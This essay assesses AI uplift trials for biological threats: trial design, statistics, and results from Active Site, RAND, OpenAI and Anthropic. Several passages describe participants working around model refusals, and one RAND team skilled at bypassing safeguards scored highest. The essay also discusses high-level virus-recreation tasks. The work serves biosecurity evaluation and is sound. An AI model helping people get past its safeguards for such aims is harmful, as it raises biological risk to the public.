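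Beam's lower score may also reflect refusals more than a lack of ability. On a benchmark of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 65% and Kimi K3 no more than 36%, though the two scored almost the same on the virology questions. If the version in the trial refused about as often, someone who retrained Beam might get considerably more help from it.

The argument for comparing a new model with its rivals is that releasing it adds little danger if an equally helpful one is already available to download. But the baseline rises as rival models improve, so ten releases that each added three percentage points would add 30 in total without any single trial finding more than three. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reflection AI could have reported both total uplift and the difference between the models if it had included a third group with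 only a search engine.

### Whether participants may ask other people

In their wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues let the comparison group use search engines, databases and online textbooks, and read forums and social media. But participants could not post, comment or vote, or use chatrooms, messaging apps or email.

A real attacker could post a question on a forum or email a professor with a plausible cover story, so a trial that forbids this may set the baseline too low. One remedy is to give both groups every tool the adversary would realistically have and give only one group the AI. The comparison remains fair because the AI is still the only difference between the groups.

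Help from strangers could raise or lower the measured uplift. The model adds less if a stranger can answer the same question, but more if the stranger tells a confused novice what to ask the model.

The remedy also has practical problems. Strangers on a forum may copy their answers from a chatbot, which would give the comparison group indirect AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a similar problem with search engines that have AI built in. Participants from the two groups might also find and advise each other. A compromise would be to give everyone the same number of hours with a human adviser who is not allowed to use AI.

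How much outside help is realistic depends on the adversary. A lone actor might avoid asking anyone for fear of the police, while a group with a state sponsor might have a specialist to call.

### Experts as their own controls

Experts are harder to study than novices because they differ so much. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty may both count as experts, but they could perform very differently even without AI. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison on average, but with only a few experts in each group, one group may get most of the best people by chance.

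In a crossover trial, each person completes one task with AI and a similar task without it, so the researchers compare people with themselves. Half the participants use AI first and half use it second, so that any benefit from practice cancels out. The researchers also vary which task people do with AI, in case one is easier.

The gain in precision can be very large. Let B be the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of experts' typical scores, and W the standard deviation of one expert's scores from task to task. If AI helps everyone about equally, the standard error of the estimated gain with N participants is:

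- Two separate groups of equal size: √(4(B² + W²)/N)
- Crossover: √(2W²/N)

If B is 20 points and W is 10, the standard error is about 7 points for a trial that splits 40 experts into two groups and about 2 points for a crossover trial with the same 40. A crossover trial with only four experts would be as precise as the two-group trial, but four people would be too few to represent all experts.

The design's main weakness is that what people learn in the first session carries over to the second. An expert who picks up a useful trick from the AI may use it later when working without the AI, which makes the AI look less helpful than it was. Using a different task in each session reduces this problem, but the tasks have to be equally difficult. A long laboratory project is also hard to run twice.

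The crossover group in the study by Gupta and colleagues did not follow this design, despite its name. Everyone in it worked without the model first and then revised the same plan, so the effects of practice and extra time could not cancel out.

The post published by METR, whose author helped run the laboratory trial reported by Hong and colleagues, calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. It warns that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Small pilots can still be useful if researchers closely observe how people use the AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot too small to give a statistically significant result, recommends such observation.

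### A checklist of mismatches

The table is for comparing a study with the adversary it is supposed to represent. Where the likely error could be in either direction, adding participants won't correct it.

| Check | Mismatch to look for | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The adversary may have a degree, but the participants may not | Misses any uplift that needs prior knowledge |
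| Skill with AI | The adversary uses AI daily, but the participants are new to it | Uplift looks too small |
| Group size | The adversary is a team, but the participants work alone | Could go either way |
| Facilities | The adversary has a small budget, but the participants get an equipped laboratory | Success rates look too high in both groups; uplift could go either way |
| Time | The adversary has months, but the participants have hours | Could go either way |
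| Motivation | The adversary is committed, but the participants earn the same whether or not they succeed | Success rates look too low in both groups; uplift could go either way |
| Scope of the task | The adversary must choose, make and use a weapon, but the study covers only some of this | Misses help with the other stages |
| Safeguards | The adversary can avoid refusals, but the participants can't | Uplift looks too small |
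| Advice from people | The adversary can ask for help, but the participants can't | Could go either way |
| Comparison group | The threshold concerns total uplift, but the comparison group has a rival model | Uplift looks too small if the rival also helps |
| Hidden AI use | The comparison group should have no AI, but some members use it | Uplift looks too small if the AI helps them |

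## Judging the trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial of AI uplift took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave half of them access to AI. Hong and colleagues reported that AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain, and other studies found that AI helped novices a lot with written tasks.

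### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but most of them had some scientific education. About four in five were undergraduates, half came from a biological field, and another third came from other STEM fields.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The comparison group could use the internet but not AI. The other group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

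The three core tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
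| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it, so luck for one or two people could have put the AI group ahead.

AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. More people in the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but that is weaker evidence, because excluding people who dropped out can leave the groups less comparable than random assignment made them.

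Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group did better on 21. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 out of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people appear at every step and an early lead carries over to later ones. Still, the results suggest that AI helped people get started and get further before they failed.

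Because so few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. For the three core tasks together, it estimated a ratio of 1.32 even though the AI group did slightly worse on them, because the model also uses results from the other tasks. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it suggests a modest gain but does not prove one.

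The trial's results apply best to a person with some scientific education who works alone, has free use of a good laboratory and can't ask anyone for help. That is fairly close to the novice in OpenAI's High threshold. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could have done the whole project by themselves.

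### How large a gain the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group. The success rate without AI was about a third of what they had assumed, which made any given ratio between the two groups' success rates much harder to detect.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it:

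n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 7.85 reflects the usual choice of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% therefore takes 7.85 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066², or about 320 people per group, while Active Site had about 76.

| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubling of the actual rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
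| A tripling of the actual rate | 6.6% | 19.8% | 100 |
| The rates the researchers assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% | 65 |
| Ten percentage points from a low baseline | 1% | 11% | 85 |
| Ten percentage points from a middling baseline | 50% | 60% | 385 |

With 76 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting AI's effect only if AI had raised the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Hong and colleagues used a statistical test that can detect only improvement, which requires fewer people, but detecting a doubling would still have taken about 250 people per group, more than three times the number they had.

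The result is nevertheless evidence against a large effect. Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but four did. According to METR (2026), the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

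The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier modelled the risk if a trial found a ten-point gain among STEM graduates. The AI models of mid-2025 probably did not help that much, at least within eight weeks. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring if a threshold depends on percentage points, but much less so if it depends on whether AI doubles a novice's chances.

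### Novices on written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains when novices worked on a computer. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The 57 participants formed two separate cohorts:

- Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it.
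- Another 47 people had STEM backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one coding task, either with AI or without it.

The comparison was again with the internet alone, and the models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The paper's best-known finding is that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate". That number is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about 3.5.

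Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who were using them. On one set of biology questions, the best model got 61% and the novices with AI got 42%. Many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers, so the study measured how well the models answer questions at least as much as what novices can do with them.

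AI made no difference in one exercise, in which the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper containing the key method. People without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that part of AI's value lies in finding the right document. If so, an adversary who already has the document gains less from AI.

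All the results on written questions came from only ten people, so the findings may not hold for other novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most would-be attackers lack. The study is most relevant to the early stages of an attack, when a patient person without training in biology is looking for information and making decisions.

Planning a whole attack is a harder written task. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had far fewer critical failures.

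It is unclear which adversary these participants represented. Anthropic treats the result as evidence about "a non-expert malicious actor". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had 8–10 people, whom Anthropic contracted through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that recruit workers for AI projects. Neither account describes the participants' scientific training. Such companies can supply people with doctorates or people with no scientific background, so the participants may not match the person with a "basic technical background" in Anthropic's lower threshold.

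Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice. Zhang and colleagues report that the planning trials contributed to that decision. The safeguards were a reasonable precaution, but groups of 8–10 people are too small to show how much the model helped.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found large gains on a written task. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI tested feasibility in a laboratory, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion. The institute also said its internal studies showed that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But success alone doesn't demonstrate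 uplift, since more than half of Active Site's internet-only group kept cells alive.

### Two small laboratory pilots

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its own employees, none of whom had done laboratory biology before. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how they tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five used the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

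On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all the steps. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. But one of these people in each group had not made the protein, so only two without AI and three with it succeeded.

With groups of five, a difference is statistically significant only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. The pilot was therefore unlikely to settle anything, and its authors don't claim that it did. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the result is more relevant to a beginner who has a specialist nearby than to someone working alone.

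The pilot was more useful for showing how AI can mislead a beginner. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that had vision and voice, the model's instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers say o1 largely solved this problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

Anthropic ran its own pilot in 2024 that tested eight people on basic laboratory procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone, including those without AI, did surprisingly well, so AI had little room to improve their results.

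The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks make a gain in percentage points easier to detect, since detecting a ten-point gain takes about 85 people per group when the baseline is 1% but 385 when it is 50%. However, as Active Site discovered, they are poorly suited to measuring a ratio. Trial designers therefore need to decide which kind of gain they care about before they choose the task.

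### Why novices gained more on paper

Differences between the models can't be the main reason the two larger studies seem to conflict, because both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also used Opus 4 in its planning trial.

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers expressed the gains. The table puts some of the results on the same two scales.

| Study and task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Change in percentage points |
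|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tests | 5% | 17% | 3.5 | +12 |
| Zhang and colleagues, practical virology | 5% | 28% | 5.4 | +23 |
| Zhang and colleagues, key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | 0.9 | −5 |
| Hong and colleagues, keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | +14 |
| Hong and colleagues, all core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 |
| Los Alamos, protein confirmed | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | +20 |

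In percentage points, the gain in keeping cells alive is about as large as the average gain on the computer tests. The ratio of success rates with and without AI is much smaller for that task because so many people could do it without AI. The margins of error also overlap slightly, since Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with a ratio as low as about 2.4, and Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task goes up to 2.6.

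That still leaves a real difference on the hardest laboratory tasks. A novice can copy a correct answer into a written test without understanding it, but in the laboratory they have to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the advice by hand. Many written tests also use questions that experts wrote in technical language, so the novice doesn't have to work out what the problem is.

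Active Site's participants had trouble getting good help from the AI models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which could have shown the model what had gone wrong. People who used AI more were not clearly more likely to keep their cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

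Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Inexperience may not fully explain why AI helps novices less with physical work than with written work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

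### When the advice was wrong

Some people thought the Active Site result confirmed that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. Others thought it showed only that the models of 2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, partly supports the second view. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models and checked what the participants had actually done.

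They concentrated on assembling DNA, the core task at which the AI group did slightly worse. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method of joining them, a problem that a model might be expected to solve. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so most seemed to have failed because of poor laboratory skills.

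But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked and 17 had a workable one. The success rate of the physical work among people with workable plans was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%.

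If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had still succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have assembled the DNA. That is twice the actual figure. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. The 25 would also still have had to produce the virus, which only 18% of the group managed to do.

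Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made. The 2025 models also handled badly written questions much less well, which matters especially for novices. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but this evidence comes from testing the models' advice, not from watching new participants try to follow it.

SecureBio also helped run the study by Zhang and colleagues, and its staff have argued publicly that practical skill is a weak defence. This is no reason to dismiss the analysis, which relies on notebooks and transcripts that others could check. But it would be more convincing if researchers without a stake in the debate repeated it.

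AI companies release models much faster than anyone can run this kind of trial. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although METR thinks later ones could be quicker and recommends running them about every six months. A September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues still cites the Active Site trial as its evidence on laboratory work by novices. The best public evidence is therefore about models more than a year out of date.

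### Whether practical skill protects against novices

The reanalysis is relevant to an older dispute about tacit knowledge. The Los Alamos researchers hold that a lack of skill often stops an untrained person more than a lack of information does. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of state weapons programmes suggests the same. On this view, even perfect advice from a model would not turn many novices into competent biologists.

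Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so it is dangerous to rely on inexperience as a defence.

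Many people have acquired the relevant biology skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a biological engineering competition. The skills can therefore be taught, but most of these people had teachers, courses and colleagues.

The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers, and it gives each side some support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and visual judgement. But few people in either group could assemble the DNA or produce the virus. The reanalysis suggests that bad plans caused many of the DNA assembly failures, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than the original results implied, though 17 people still failed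 despite having a workable plan.

The two sides are also partly talking about different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied governments that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, while Jia and colleagues are worried about someone who needs to succeed only once. Expert judgement could be essential for producing weapons reliably and much less important for succeeding once.

The success rate without AI may be as important as the uplift. About one in 15 people with only the internet (five of 76) completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Righetti's risk model assumed that only 1% of STEM graduates could do the laboratory work for a dangerous virus. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Active Site paid its participants, supplied the laboratory and set simpler tasks. Still, one in 15 is too many to treat inexperience as a reliable barrier, with or without AI.

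### What the result says about stronger actors

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an AI safety test measured and which claims that supports. Active Site measured whether mid-2025 models helped inexperienced individuals with a set of laboratory tasks. The result supports the claim that those models did not greatly increase such people's chance of completing the core tasks in eight weeks. It is only weak evidence for a similar claim about people with no scientific education, because they were a small minority of the participants, though the small Beam trial adds some support.

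The trial provides almost no evidence about trained scientists, although the reanalysis makes it more plausible that they would gain more from AI than novices. If novices failed because they followed wrong advice, someone who could recognise the errors might have benefited from the rest of the advice.

Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI at keeping cells alive, and found no clear evidence that they did. But nearly all their participants were beginners, so they couldn't test this at higher levels of skill.

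The result doesn't apply to groups either, because participants worked alone and couldn't contact anyone for help. A group could give the practical work to its most skilled member and make several attempts at once. If ten novices worked independently, each with a 6.6% chance of success, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one succeeded. Few groups could equip laboratories for ten people, but the calculation shows why a low success rate for individuals doesn't imply a low rate for an organisation.

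State programmes, which might gain mainly speed or a new kind of weapon, are even further from what these trials measured. None of the trials asked participants to invent anything. AI did seem to save novices six days on one task, learning to keep cells alive, but we can't infer from that how much time a team of professionals would save.

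## Judging the trials with students, scientists and mixed teams

All the public uplift trials with people above novice level seem to consist of planning and writing. They can show whether AI improves a scientist's plan, but not whether the scientist could carry it out. Two trials from 2024 found no significant gain. Anthropic's later trials with PhD biologists found large gains, although the plans still contained serious mistakes.

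### Fifteen teams with different backgrounds

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which 15 teams of three played groups planning a biological attack. Each of the 12 main teams was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew how to use language models. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two teams also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

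Plans from the main teams with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans from those without it scored 3.52. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

The published scores give a 95% interval for AI's effect of about -1.2 to +0.8 points. The exercise is therefore evidence against a large gain from those models, but it could have missed a modest one. The models also had their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet.

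The other three teams all had AI and worked on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest results of the 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards but had little experience in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest result.

Two teams with the same model and the same scenario ended up four points apart, while the average difference between teams with and without AI was 0.2 points. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a team mattered more than its access to AI. But the best team had little training in biology, so the result doesn't show that such training made the difference. Its members did well mostly by reading scientific papers carefully, and they got little of the plan from the model. Their score may be slightly too high,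 since they skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

### OpenAI's biologists and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale.

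AI raised the average score by 0.88 points among the PhD biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the company notes that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome. AI didn't make either group faster.

With only 25 people in each half, a gain must be large, at least 0.7 standard deviations, for even an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI also points out that the usual statistical tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, although missing a real danger may be far worse. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned readers not to treat this study or RAND's as conclusive.

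The study judged separate tasks rather than whole plans. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn how to make one complete weapon. Very few answers scored 9 or 10, except in the first stage, which was about ideas.

The PhD biologists' gain was three and a half times the students', but this doesn't show that experts benefit more, because the two groups differed in safeguards as well as training. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. OpenAI declines to compare the groups because the students turned out to be more educated and experienced than it had expected. On two of the five stages, students with GPT-4 did about as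 well as PhD biologists without it.

### PhD biologists and a known virus

Most of the later published trials with PhD biologists are Anthropic's. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The company reports its results in the system cards it publishes with new models.

In one series of trials, PhD biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for recreating a virus that is difficult to work with but already described in the scientific literature. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, the trial of that model used a version without safeguards, and so did the later trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Graders gave each protocol a score between 0 and 1 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make it unworkable.

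| Model | Average score with AI | Ratio to internet-only group | Gain in score (calculated) | Critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 0.64 | 1.7 or 2.4 | 0.27 or 0.37 | 4.3 |

The last row is less certain because the Mythos Preview card shows the scores only in a chart. Published readings of the chart put the internet-only group at either 0.37 or 0.27, so the row gives two ratios. The card's text states that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group.

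Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided that either a ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing capability. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, and an average score of 0.68 instead of 0.67 would have been enough to pass the first threshold. The groups had only 10 and 11 people, so the trial could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The ratio also depended on how long people had to work. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as those in the Opus 4 trial, and the internet-only group did better as a result. Compared with the weaker internet-only group from the Opus 4 trial, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of 2.4, though that comparison would be unfair because the extra time presumably helped the AI group too. It still shows a weakness of ratios for skilled participants, since no model could double the internet-only group's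 score if that score were above 0.5.

Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos Preview reports an average of 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old threshold of 4.5. By then Anthropic had adopted a stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8 failures and no longer listed a ratio. The change is reasonable in one respect, because a protocol with four critical failures is far from working. But readers comparing the two cards could easily miss that the newer model would have passed the old test.

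Anthropic had also changed what it used the trial to judge. With Opus 4.5 it was help to state programmes, and with Mythos Preview it was help with known weapons, for which its threshold names people with basic technical backgrounds. The participants were PhD biologists both times, so they had too few resources to represent a state programme and too much training to represent the people named in the known-weapons threshold. They are good stand-ins for a trained scientist trying to make a known weapon, whom neither threshold describes.

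None of the 12 people with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. Uplift was therefore zero when measured by the share of people who produced something workable, although the protocols were much better. A count of successes is closer to the danger, but a falling number of critical failures can give some warning before anyone succeeds.

In a second trial, ten PhD biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview, again without safeguards, to plan a catastrophe involving a biological agent. Graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. In several cases the model elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for this trial, so the "uplift" here is the graders' opinion.

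### Generalists and specialists

"Expert" can mean anyone with a biology PhD or one of the few people who know a particular kind of pathogen well, and the two groups got different results from the same model, Mythos Preview. The ten PhD biologists had no background in weapons or defence, and their plans had serious gaps. Most of the more than a dozen specialists worked with the model towards plans that they judged to have only narrow gaps, but Anthropic assumes that such specialists could find a credible route without AI. The specialists' median rating for the model's help was 2 out of 4, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None of them gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

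The specialists' main benefit was therefore speed. Anthropic concedes that on "a very literal reading" of its threshold for novel weapons, many models already give significant help, because they make capable people more productive. The company meant a larger effect and said it would probably revise the wording.

Under the revised threshold in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model qualifies if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A study now needs to test whether ordinary scientists with AI can do what specialists do, rather than whether scientists do better with AI than without it.

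One defensive exercise in the card comes close to testing this. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

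That sounds close to what the new threshold describes, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it, because the model has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The exercise can't settle the matter because every team had the model, so nobody knows how far apart the generalists and specialists would have been without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without AI, but people are often wrong about what they could have done.

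Biology specialists again gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tested its predecessor rated the new model the same or lower. Of three chemists, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third rated its help at 0. With panels this small, the choice of experts could easily change the result. Most of these tests used a version without safeguards.

### The argument for measuring experts first

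Some people who work on biosecurity argue that developers should measure expert uplift before novice uplift. Experts ask a model better questions and catch more of its mistakes, so they can use a new ability as soon as a model has it, while novices can use it only once models are good enough to make up for what novices don't know. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may therefore release several models that are already dangerous when scientists use them.

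The evidence that experts ask better questions is thin. OpenAI read ten answers from each of its groups and found that the PhD biologists had asked GPT-4 for more detail. Science fellows at Anthropic who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 said they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers. This advantage may be shrinking, since the reanalysis of the Active Site trial found that 2026 models handle badly written questions much better than 2025 models did.

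Trained biologists may already have lost their advantage over novices on one written task. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol five times, alone but with extra software tools. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, while the PhD biologists who used it averaged 4.3. The biologists' questions and corrections seem to have added nothing, and a novice who handed in the model's own protocol might have done as well. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also often scored lower than the models they were using.

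The claim that experts catch more mistakes has better support. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, which included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, while others built those errors into their plans. But biologists with PhDs who used Mythos Preview still handed in protocols with several fatal mistakes, and specialists found more in the catastrophe plans. Several specialists who tested that model thought it was most helpful in areas the user knew little about. One of them warned that this could be an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

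### Gaining most and getting there first

On written tasks, novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues made the largest measured gains. With AI, they mostly outscored experts who didn't have it. Because the experts worked only without AI, the study can't show which group would have gained more from it. There seems to be no public trial in which novices and scientists did the same tasks with the same unrestricted model.

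It can make sense to measure experts first even if novices gain more. Suppose a plan needs 90 points out of 100 to work, and a new model raises novices from 20 to 70 and PhD biologists from 70 to 95. The novices have gained twice as much, but only the biologists can now write a working plan. An early warning depends on which group reaches 90 first, and people who start closer to it need less help to get there.

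The most informative experts to test are therefore those just below the line, such as biologists with a PhD in another part of the field. A specialist who already scores 95 is past the line, so testing them can't give any warning. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help experts in neighbouring fields bridge gaps in their knowledge, and to give people working in their own field mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

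The head start may be short if AI agents take over skilled work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let novices use specialised biological software and let experts test far more designs. The first effect brings novices closer to the line, while the second could let experts do something new, which a trial based on a known virus would not detect.

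Experts' advantage should be greatest in a laboratory, where they can already do the manual work and often recognise when it has gone wrong. But there still seems to be no public wet-lab trial comparing trained scientists with and without AI. The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues cites such a trial with novices. It also mentions CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that junior researchers used to edit genes successfully, but their success doesn't show what they would have achieved without it. A crossover trial with trained scientists could start to provide this comparison with far fewer people than Active Site needed.

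### Whether a novice threshold warns too late

Anthropic's record doesn't fit the prediction that uplift to novices will be the last kind to raise concern. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it was concerned about people with basic STEM backgrounds, but more than a year later it still held that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's expert-level threshold.

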